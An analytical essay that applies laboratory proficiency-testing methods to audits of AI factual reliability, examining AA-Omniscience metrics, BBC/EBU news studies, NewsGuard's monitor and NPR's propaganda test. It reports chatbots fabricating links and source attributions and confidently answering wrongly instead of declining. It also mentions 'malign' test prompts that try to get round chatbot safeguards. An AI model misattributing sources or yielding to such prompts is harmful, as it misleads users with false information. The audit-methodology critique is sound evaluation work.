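# Reproducible audits of factual reliability across AI vendors, using proficiency-testing methods

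## What an audit of AI factual reliability measures, and what proficiency testing is

In an audit of AI factual reliability, an organisation outside the vendor tries to measure how often an AI assistant gets facts wrong. An assistant here is a deployed product that answers questions, such as a chatbot app or the AI summary above search results. The auditor asks the assistant a set of questions, compares each reply with a reference answer and publishes a figure, usually an error rate, which is the share of graded answers that are factually wrong under a stated rule.

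Proficiency testing comes from chemical and medical laboratories. An organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, each measures it and reports a result, and the organiser scores the results against criteria fixed in advance. An AI auditor is in much the same position as one of those laboratories. It reports a number that other people will act on, and nobody can tell from the number alone how much of it is due to the assistant rather than the auditor's method.

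### The auditor's problem

Suppose an auditor puts the same 500 questions to assistants P and Q and publishes error rates of 12% for P and 16% for Q. Q may be less reliable, but the gap could also have other causes. It could be due to chance. For two independent random samples of 500 answers, the standard error of the gap is √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.16 × 0.84/500), or about 2.2 percentage points, so a 4-point gap is less than two standard errors. Q's vendor may also have changed the product between the two test sessions. The wording of the questions may happen to suit P. The grader, whether a person or another AI model, may have been stricter with Q, perhaps because Q writes longer replies that contain more to object to.

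A dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results, concerned points like these. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October and again in February, based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Accuracy was 85% in October, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and 91% in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. With that many searches, the standard error of the change is about 0.7 points, so chance cannot explain the 6-point rise. Google objected that SimpleQA contained incorrect target answers and that Oumi had relied on a single AI model for grading, and running more searches would not have settled either objection.

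Scores can also change when only the test has changed. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, replaced the grading model on three of its tests, updated a fourth test and revised its published scores. Most models' scores on the firm's composite index changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Defining the measurand

An auditor has to define what a figure measures before asking whether a gap is real. In metrology, the science of measurement, the exact quantity to be measured is called the measurand. "The reliability of assistant P" is too vague to define a measurand. A nearly complete definition is "the share of P's answers that contain a factual error, for these 500 questions, in English, through the free consumer app, in the first two weeks of March", although it doesn't specify what to do when P declines to answer.

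That last detail can reverse a ranking. AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A grading model sorts each reply into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place: "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that pleads uncertainty counts as not attempted. Writing *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the number of replies in each class, in that order, the published measures are:

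- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A plain error rate would be *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*). The hallucination rate has the same numerator, but its denominator leaves out every correct answer. It describes how a model behaves once its knowledge has run out: does it guess, or does it admit that it doesn't know? Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of October 2026, keeps this definition. Here is what it does to two invented assistants, R and S, that each face 100 questions:

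| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 18/20 = 90% |
| S | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% | 25/50 = 50% |

A user who asks all 100 questions gets fewer falsehoods from R, yet R has by far the worse hallucination rate.

The same reversal appears in published results. The error rate equals the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy), so readers can calculate it from the published figures. Jackson and colleagues gave xAI's Grok 4 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%, which means that it answered about 39% of all questions wrongly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which means an error rate of about 37%. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate is 22 points higher than Grok 4's, but its error rate is about 2 points lower. The two tests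 were five months apart and may have used different grading models, so the 2-point difference should not carry much weight, but the error rates are still much closer than the hallucination rates.

The two measures often agree. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the plain error rate must have dropped by more than two fifths.

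The denominator of the hallucination rate is easy to misreport. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to 142% of its answers. The 88% applies only to the remaining 46% of answers, so about 40% of all answers were wrong. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, which agrees, within rounding, with the index score of 13 in the same article.

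The plain error rate is also flawed, because an assistant that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. Its Omniscience Index would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Any single figure leaves out differences that matter to users, as the autumn 2026 results show. Claude Fable 5.1 had 68% accuracy and a net score (the current name for the index) of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Solving the two formulas together gives roughly 59% correct, under 5% wrong and the rest partial or declined. Someone who can look things up elsewhere might well prefer Carbon, while someone who needs an answer to most questions and can tolerate more errors might prefer Fable. Auditors have to decide which of these needs they are measuring for, and state it, before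 ranking any models.

### An assistant is more than its model

The measurand also depends on whether the audit tests a model or an assistant. A model is the trained network that produces text, and an assistant is the product that combines a model with the vendor's instructions, web search, safety filters and settings. AA-Omniscience tests models. Jackson and colleagues gave them no tools and told them to answer only if confident, since abstaining was better than answering wrongly. People who open a chatbot app rarely type such an instruction, and the app may search the web before it replies, so a good score on AA-Omniscience is indirect evidence about the app.

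Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explicitly distinguishes the model from the product built on it when describing another test, on long PDF files. The firm extracts the text itself instead of using the vendors' document-input features, because these "sit above the model layer" and introduce variation from product decisions. This is sensible for comparing models, but an auditor of assistants would want to include that variation, because those product decisions are part of what the user gets.

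*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much scores on general tests can differ from reliability in use. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a traveller a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and the airline had to pay. The chatbot presumably ran on a GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had close to the best scores of its time on a large set of general tests. Saxon and colleagues doubt that any such score could have predicted this failure.

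A model's name is not enough to identify what an audit tested, because the same model can be run at different settings. Jackson and colleagues, for example, list GPT-5 separately at "high" and "minimal" reasoning effort.

### Trueness, precision, repeatability and reproducibility

Once the measurand is settled, an auditor can ask how close the results come to it. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, defines trueness as the closeness of agreement between the average of a large series of results and an accepted reference value. It defines precision as the closeness of agreement between independent results under stipulated conditions. Accuracy in the standard covers both trueness and precision, whereas in AI benchmarks it normally means the share of correct answers.

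The stipulated conditions matter a great deal. Repeatability is precision when one laboratory measures identical items by the same method, with the same operator and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when different laboratories, with different operators and equipment, apply the same method to identical items. The standard's basic model writes a single result as

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

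where *m* is the general mean, *B* is the bias peculiar to one laboratory and *e* is the random error within that laboratory. The reproducibility variance is then the variance of *B* plus the variance of *e*, while repeatability involves *e* alone. A laboratory that repeats its own work can estimate *e*. It cannot see its own *B*.

Suppose an audit uses a file of 1,000 saved answers, and a panel of experts has established that 120 of them contain an error. One auditor grades the file three times and finds 118, 121 and 121 errors. Another finds 149, 150 and 151. Both have good repeatability, but the second auditor's counts average 30 too high, even though they are closer together. A reader who saw only those three counts could not tell that they were too high.

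Published evidence tends to be about repeatability. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in the Omniscience Index (presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, so half an index point). They used this to justify publishing results from a single run. That is reasonable, but the ten runs cannot show how close another firm's result would be, because they all used the same team and questions.

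Under ISO 5725, laboratories also follow the same written method. Two auditors who choose their own questions and definition of an error are therefore not working under reproducibility conditions. If their results disagree, the cause may be a difference in method, a bias in either team's work, or a difference in what they measured.

### How proficiency testing arose

Hospital laboratories faced this problem in the 1940s. Belk and Sunderman sent samples of known composition to hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania, and many of the values the laboratories reported were badly wrong. They published the results in 1947 as "A survey of the accuracy of chemical analyses in clinical laboratories". Larger surveys followed, including Tonks's "A study of the accuracy and precision of clinical chemistry determinations" (1963), which covered 170 Canadian laboratories.

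When the US National Bureau of Standards reviewed the literature, it found that the surveys differed too much in timing, sample size and substances measured for pooling their data to be practical. In January 1971 the federal health department had contracted with the bureau for one national survey that would produce comparable data. A related report by the bureau compared laboratories with target values from reference laboratories and found no meaningful change over two years in the overall performance of licensed or volunteer laboratories, so taking part in comparisons evidently does not guarantee improvement.

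Proficiency testing is now routine. ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisers, describes a scheme as one or more rounds of proficiency testing for a specified area of testing, measurement, calibration or inspection, as quoted in NIST's *Proficiency Testing Scheme* entry. Australia's chemical programme is typical, and its results appear in the National Measurement Institute's *Proficiency test reports 2025* (2025).

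In an ordinary round, say for lead in drinking water, the organiser prepares one large batch of water containing lead, mixes it thoroughly and bottles it. It measures a few bottles chosen at random to check that they are alike, and keeps some back to check that the lead content stays stable until the round closes. Each laboratory receives a bottle, analyses it by its usual method without knowing the answer, and reports a concentration by the deadline. The organiser sets an assigned value, which it treats as correct, using the amount of lead it added, a reference laboratory's measurement or the consensus of the participants.

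Suppose the assigned value is 10.0 micrograms per litre, and the organiser expects a standard deviation of 0.5 among competent laboratories. A result of 10.4 is unremarkable. A result of 12.0 is four standard deviations above the assigned value (a z-score of 4), so the laboratory has to look for a cause, such as a faulty calibration or contaminated glassware.

### Two ways to carry it over to AI

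An organiser could run a round for AI in two ways. In an *assistant round*, assistants replace the laboratories and questions replace the bottles. In an *auditor round*, the auditors are the participants, and the test item is a fixed set of assistants' answers that the organiser saved earlier.

| | Chemical round | Assistant round | Auditor round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Laboratories | Assistants | Auditors |
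| Test item | Bottles from one batch | Questions | Saved answers |
| Assigned value | Lead concentration | Reference answers | Expert verdict on each saved answer |
| Participant's result | A concentration | An answer | A list of errors and an error rate |
| Meaning of a poor score | The laboratory measures badly | The assistant gets facts wrong | The auditor grades badly |

Oumi's study and AA-Omniscience are both, in effect, assistant rounds, which the public mostly wants because they provide information about products. But the analogy with chemistry is weak when it comes to scoring. The organiser of a lead round subtracts one number from another, which introduces practically no error. The organiser of an assistant round has to decide whether a paragraph of free text agrees with a reference answer, and that decision is itself a measurement with its own bias.

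Suppose assistants P and Q both have a true error rate of 12%. The auditor's grader catches 90% of each assistant's errors. It also wrongly marks 2% of P's correct answers and 6% of Q's as errors, because Q's long replies are harder to grade. The expected measured error rates are then 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 12.6% for P and 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.06 = 16.1% for Q. This is almost exactly the gap in the opening example, even though the assistants are equally reliable. With 5,000 questions instead of 500, the auditor would report the same spurious gap with more confidence.

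An auditor round can expose the fault if the saved answers include plenty from both P and Q, with a sound verdict on each, because the grader's false alarms on Q's replies then show up directly. A fair comparison across vendors therefore needs auditor rounds to qualify the instrument before anyone relies on it in an assistant round. Saved answers also make good test items, like bottles from one batch, because every auditor receives identical text and no vendor can change it partway through. With a live assistant, auditors may receive different text, and the vendor can change the assistant during the round.

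However, an auditor round uses saved answers, so it does not test whether an auditor chose sensible questions, reached the product that ordinary users see, or submitted each question often enough. The experts' verdicts can also be wrong, just as SimpleQA's target answers can.

### Earlier calls for a metrology of AI

Others, including Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo in 2019, have argued for bringing measurement science to AI. In 2024, Saxon and colleagues called for a separate discipline of "model metrology". They compare AI evaluation today with microscopy in the early seventeenth century, when scientists built their own instruments, and they want specialists whose main work is building tests. They say a good test should be confined to a concrete task whose limits a domain expert can describe, be dynamic so that models cannot memorise a fixed dataset, and be easy for customers to run on their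 own systems.

Adel, Bilson and colleagues at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), insist on a basic rule of measurement science that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. They mostly discuss machine learning used as part of a measuring instrument, such as software that helps recalibrate a temperature sensor. In an audit, the AI grader fits that description better than the assistant does, and its verdicts need a stated uncertainty as much as the final error rate does.

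The demand for dynamic tests conflicts with proficiency testing, which depends on items that stay the same. If an auditor writes new questions for every round, the error rate may fall only because the new questions are easier, but questions that never change may end up in training data. Separating the two kinds of round eases this conflict, because auditors can use new questions in each assistant round while the organiser keeps the saved answers fixed. This works only if the organiser also keeps the verdicts private, since an AI grader could learn published verdicts just as an assistant could learn published questions.

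## Audits by newsrooms and fact-checkers

Newsrooms and fact-checking organisations have carried out many of the best-known audits of AI assistants. In these audits, journalists write questions about current news, put them to several assistants and grade the replies themselves.

### The BBC study of February 2025

The BBC tested OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. On 5 and 6 December 2024, its staff asked each assistant 100 questions on topics that people had searched for on Google over the previous year, such as "What caused the Valencia floods?" Every question began with a request to use BBC News sources where possible, and the BBC temporarily lifted the block that keeps these assistants off its website. Forty-five BBC journalists graded answers in their own fields, which they saw in random order with brand names removed.

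Journalists rated each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and context, as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead a reader. For example, Gemini wrote that the NHS recommends quitting smoking by methods other than vaping, although the NHS does recommend vaping to quit. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 51% of answers. Gemini had the highest rate, at over 60%, and Perplexity's was just above 40%, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*.

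The BBC says it graded 362 answers, but the ratings in its appendix add up to 323. The published percentages fit the smaller number. For example, Gemini's 46% for significant inaccuracy is 33 answers out of 72. The missing 39 answers may have an innocent explanation, but outsiders cannot work out what it is.

### The EBU-BBC study of October 2025

The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the same four assistants, which 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested in 14 languages. Between them, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to 30 core questions, plus 353 answers to extra questions on local news that some broadcasters added. They found a significant issue in 45% of the core answers, and at least a minor issue in 81%.

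The project team started with a long list of questions that BBC audiences had searched for and added data from the EBU. It kept the 30 questions on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could cite, regardless of difficulty. Because so many organisations had to coordinate, the team fixed the questions earlier than in the first BBC study, so developing stories were less likely to appear. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They used the free consumer version of each assistant with its default settings, opened a new chat for every question, and again asked the assistant to use their own reporting where possible.

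Journalists received written and video briefings with examples of each grade. Each broadcaster's project team then checked every significant issue its journalists had reported for clear evidence and correct classification, and the central team reviewed the data again. Because the project teams checked only reported issues, they could remove false alarms but could not find errors in answers that journalists had marked as clean.

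### What Gemini's 76% consisted of

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. The appendix gives the counts for each criterion, from which a reader can calculate the following shares of answers with a significant issue:

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
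| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Direct quotes (only answers with quotes) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual inaccuracies among the four assistants. The journalists found them in 94 of its 675 answers, compared with 135 of 678 for ChatGPT. If the answers were independent, this 6-point gap would be about three standard errors, while Gemini's 2-point lead over Perplexity could easily be chance. The main text of EBU's report combines factual accuracy with the accuracy of quotes, on which Gemini did worst. On the combined measure, the rates for all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%.

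The order changes again if minor inaccuracies count too. ChatGPT then has an inaccuracy in 51% of answers, Gemini in 50%, Perplexity in 46% and Copilot in 45%, so Gemini drops from first place to third.

Gemini gave no link to any specific article in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources, typically by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that the opening request to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have led Gemini to credit the broadcaster without actually using its sources. Few ordinary users would type such a request, so if the EBU is right, Gemini's rate without it could be a good deal lower than 76%.

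EBU (2025) attributed the 76% largely to sourcing in its press release. Only the appendix shows which assistant gets facts wrong most often, and that result is nearly the opposite of the headline.

### Countries and graders

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of evaluations (the Finnish broadcaster Yle contributed two, in Finnish and Swedish). Each set contained only about 120 answers, so some of this variation is due to chance. But if the true rate were 45% in every set, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 18 points, far less than the observed 41.

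Something therefore differed between the broadcasters, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell what. The assistants may work worse or find fewer good sources in some languages, and some newsrooms may grade more strictly than others. Each broadcaster graded only the answers it collected for its own market, so country and grader always changed together. The EBU warned that its study was not designed for comparing countries, and acknowledged that differences in grading probably contributed to the spread.

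Exchanging a small sample of answers would have helped the organisers compare how strictly the broadcasters graded. ARD, ZDF and SRF, for example, all worked in German and could have graded some of each other's answers without translation. If SRF had found many more errors than ARD in the same answers, the organisers would have had an estimate of how much stricter SRF was.

This problem affects the comparison between assistants less, because every broadcaster graded all four. A strict newsroom raises all four rates, although not necessarily by the same amount. There is also fairly good evidence for the EBU's claim that the failings are systemic, since even the lowest of the 23 results was 26%. The evidence is weaker for accuracy alone, because the broadcaster with the lowest rate reported significant issues in just 8% of answers.

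### Did the assistants improve?

The EBU team looked for a trend by comparing only the BBC's evaluations from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the standard error of the change is about 4 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Significant inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, which could well be due to chance.

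However, the first round used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro, while the second used the free versions of all three. The questions also changed. For the first round, the BBC sought questions from people who wanted to understand a topic in depth rather than look up a fact. The second round included "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?", which caused fewer significant issues (excluding sourcing) than any other core question. Easier questions could account for some of the 14-point improvement, but it is hard to tell how much.

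### NewsGuard's False Claims Monitor

NewsGuard is a company that rates news websites and keeps a catalogue of false claims spreading online. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard's analysts take ten of these claims and write three prompts about each. The "innocent" prompt is a neutral question about the claim. The "leading" prompt is a request for more details, worded as if the claim were true. The "malign" prompt is an attempt to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Each chatbot gets all 30 prompts, and the analysts class each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. They count a reply as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

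In the June 2025 edition of *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) reported 94 false replies, 38 non-responses and 198 debunks from 11 chatbots. The most widely repeated claim was that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane entering Iran during its war with Israel. Six of the 11 chatbots repeated it as fact, and Britain's *Telegraph* had also carried the story. NewsGuard checked the flight histories, and both the tracking website and the airline confirmed that no such flight had entered Iranian airspace.

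NewsGuard published only combined results in the first year of its chatbot audits. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defended this by arguing that all chatbots share the same weaknesses and that naming a "worst offender" would distract from them. NewsGuard began publishing results for each chatbot with the August 2025 edition. Desmarais (2025) reported the rates of false replies for the two worst chatbots, Inflection's Pi and Perplexity, and The Decoder reported those for the two best, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

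With 30 prompts, such rates are very imprecise. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the 95% range for an observed rate *p* from *n* prompts as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

A chatbot that fails 10 of 30 prompts has a rate of 33% and a range from about 19% to 51%. For the four named chatbots, the results are:

| | False replies out of 30 | Rate | 95% range |
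|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 10% | 3–26% |
| Gemini | 5 | 17% | 7–34% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 47% | 30–64% |
| Pi | 17 | 57% | 39–73% |

The test can distinguish Claude from Pi, but it cannot show whether Claude is better than Gemini. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the 30 prompts cover only ten claims. In the extreme case, where a chatbot always gets the same result on all three prompts about a claim, the range for a 33% rate would widen to about 13–63%.

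NewsGuard (2025) justified naming the chatbots by saying that a year of audits had made its data on each company robust enough. But the August rates are all multiples of 1/30, so they evidently come from a single month's audit of 30 prompts. A year of monthly audits would give about 360 prompts per chatbot and a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, if the prompts were independent.

The headline finding also depends on the starting month and the denominator. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2025 with August 2024. NewsGuard (2024) had reported a much higher rate at the monitor's launch a month earlier, for which MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) adds another month. The last column below leaves out the non-responses:

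| Edition | False | Non-response | Debunked | False, as a share of replies that took a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The false rate in NewsGuard's audits nearly doubled from August 2024 to August 2025, the year that the headline covers. But it rose by only 5 percentage points from the launch edition to August 2025, and it fell among replies that took a position. The rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard picks new claims for each edition, so the claims may be harder in some months than in others.

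The company disclosed part of this in its August 2025 release, which reported that the broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as failures, had fallen from 49% to 35%. It attributed the rise in falsehoods to chatbots now searching the web and no longer declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that the same changes had made chatbots more useful and accurate on some prompts.

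Critics have objected that leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because some real users have an agenda and propagandists use chatbots to write false articles. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but a weaker reason to average their results with those from innocent prompts. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed to refuse a harmful task, but it may still identify the claim as false if asked directly. The average also weights the three prompt types equally, as if a third of users were propagandists. Reporting a separate rate for each type would answer the objection, although each rate would then rest on ten prompts per chatbot.

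### The Tow Center's citation test

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the narrower skill of identifying a news article from an excerpt. In the test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Across the 1,600 queries, the tools generally failed to decline when they could not answer accurately, and some invented links. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, which is another reason to be cautious about the BBC's comparison between paid and free products.

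The main advantage of this design is that its reference answers are hard to dispute. An article has one headline and one date, so grading needs much less judgement than deciding whether a paragraph about tariffs could mislead. Testing each tool with 200 queries also gives a margin of error of at most about 7 percentage points either way, compared with about 17 for NewsGuard's 30 queries.

However, the measurand is far from everyday use. Few people paste in a passage and ask where it came from, and a tool can get a citation wrong while giving the facts correctly. The researchers deliberately chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a normal Google search. This shows that the task was possible, but it rules out a fair comparison with Google, which had already found every source. Some of the publishers also blocked AI crawlers. A tool might have had no permitted way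 to find their articles, so the sensible reply was to decline.

### The NPR-NewsGuard test of August 2026

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a test run with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Each narrative had a neutral question and a leading one, but no malign prompt. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July 2026. When given a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

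Under NPR's unusually clear coding rules, a grader checks whether the reply opens with a direct and accurate answer (or challenges the false premise), whether it accurately analyses the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether it reaches the right conclusion. A reply that meets all three criteria is coded as a debunk, one that meets none as a complete fail, and any other as "muddled". On average the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives.

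NPR's headline said that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", though their 75% debunk rate was the same as the one NewsGuard's monitor had found in July 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate of false replies in January 2026 at more than 28%, close to the roughly one-quarter of replies that NPR classed as muddled or failed. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since NPR left out the malign prompts and the less popular chatbots. Still, much of the difference in tone seems to arise because NewsGuard compared chatbots with an ideal of no false replies, while NPR compared them with ordinary search engines.

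For that comparison, NPR counted a chatbot's reply as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all, and a page of search results only if every relevant link uncritically repeated the falsehood. By this rule, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI search summaries failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while most of Microsoft Bing's failed to. But Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions. If 14 appeared and eight failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 33% to 79%, so Bing's result is very uncertain.

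Google objected to the methodology even though its products did well. Its spokesperson said that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo, whose summaries NPR also tested, made a similar complaint. NPR described a Meta AI reply that illustrates the disagreement about context. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count such a reply as a debunk. That seems right for readers who stop after the first paragraph, though a careful reader would have had some doubt.

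### What these audits do well

These audits resemble ordinary use more closely than many standard AI benchmarks do. The EBU took its questions from actual searches, kept the audience's wording and tested the products in their default state. The NPR test included the AI summaries that people see whether or not they want them.

The graders know their subjects. When Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, journalists at Czech Radio knew that the law neither bans nor explicitly permits it. A grader who relied on a brief search might well have accepted the answer. The EBU's participants reported that a single reply could take hours to check, and few other auditors are likely to do that much skilled work.

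After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped generating summaries for them, and Google said that some of its responses had changed too. These changes help users who ask those questions. But once vendors have seen the questions, auditors cannot reuse them to measure general improvement, because the vendors may have fixed only those items.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts failures into detailed types, with examples. It lists eight types of inaccuracy, including outdated information and false causal links. Organisations that adopted these definitions would at least be looking for the same errors.

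### Recurring shortcomings

The EBU's 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for the World Cup question to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?". The published figures suggest a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between questions. If the 30 were a random sample of news questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone would be about 10/√30, or 2 points, compared with under 1 point for 2,709 independent answers. Adding more languages would not reduce this error. The EBU defends the design on practical grounds, since the work relies on human journalists, and it acknowledged that the method would have to change to run at a larger scale.

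Talbot and Olson collected 330 replies from 11 chatbots using 30 prompts, so each chatbot answered each prompt once. The Tow Center's 1,600 queries also included only one attempt per chatbot at each prompt. The BBC acknowledged that users can receive different answers to the same question. NewsGuard says that repeating its audits weeks later will probably give different results, which it considers evidence of how chatbots evolve rather than of a flaw in the audit. This may often be true, since vendors update their products and new fact-checks appear online. But an auditor who has run each prompt once cannot tell such changes from random variation. Repeating even a few prompts on the same day would show how much the replies vary when nothing else has changed.

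The way an audit selects its topics limits what its results can show. NewsGuard tests only false claims that are spreading, and argues that the stakes are highest there. Google has complained that such queries are rare, and both can be right. The NPR test gives useful evidence about resistance to propaganda but very little about how often Gemini is wrong on an average day. The EBU tried to avoid this problem and stressed that its questions were not adversarial. However, its selection rule favoured stories that many broadcasters had already covered, for which good sources should be easy to find. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, also started from questionable claims in its 2026 tests, so its results have the same limited scope as NewsGuard's.

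Some audits do not document which model versions they tested. In its first study, the BBC listed the underlying models of Copilot and Gemini as "not specified". The May edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a version number for only one of 11 chatbots, ChatGPT-5.2. The January edition had listed the same version, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available by April. Either the tested product still ran the older model or nobody had updated the list. Auditors are only partly to blame, because some vendors do not tell users which model is answering. The EBU recorded that the free versions of Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. An auditor can still record the date, the subscription tier and whatever the screen shows, as the EBU did.

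The BBC, the EBU, NewsGuard and NPR all published their headline rates without a margin of error. The clearest case is NewsGuard's June 2025 figure of 28.49%, whose two decimal places suggest a precision that 330 replies cannot provide. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 34%, and it would be wider if it accounted for the prompts covering only ten claims. NPR's "about three-quarters" better reflects the precision of its result. The EBU warned that results for individual broadcasters were less robust because of their small samples, but did not say by how much. The BBC reported "moderate" agreement between graders in a small test, but did not include that uncertainty in its 51% figure.

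The auditors also have interests of their own. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the EBU study, is suing OpenAI over copyright. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use to build safeguards. Hiding the brand names from graders, as the BBC and the EBU did, guards against favoring one vendor over another, but it does not prevent a newsroom from being too strict with all of them. The EBU's detailed definitions and published examples offer some protection by letting outsiders dispute individual verdicts. A stronger check would be to give a sample of the same answers to graders with no stake in the result.

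## Several organisations testing the same systems

In the fourteen months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, at least five organisations tested how AI assistants answer questions about voting or the campaign. They worked separately, each with its own questions and rules for what counts as an error, so this was not strictly an interlaboratory comparison. But several tested the same assistants within a few months of each other, so their results give some idea of how much an assistant's score depends on who measures it. Voting suits such comparisons because most questions about it have an official answer.

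### The five audits

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, documented its test in the most detail. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in mid-June 2026 on the election rules of ten states. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as "Can someone else return my ballot for me in Ohio?", and five leading questions about past controversies or disputed claims. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Before grading the answers to the ordinary questions, they compiled a full reference answer to each question from official sources. A language model then flagged possible faults, and seven analysts decided the grades.

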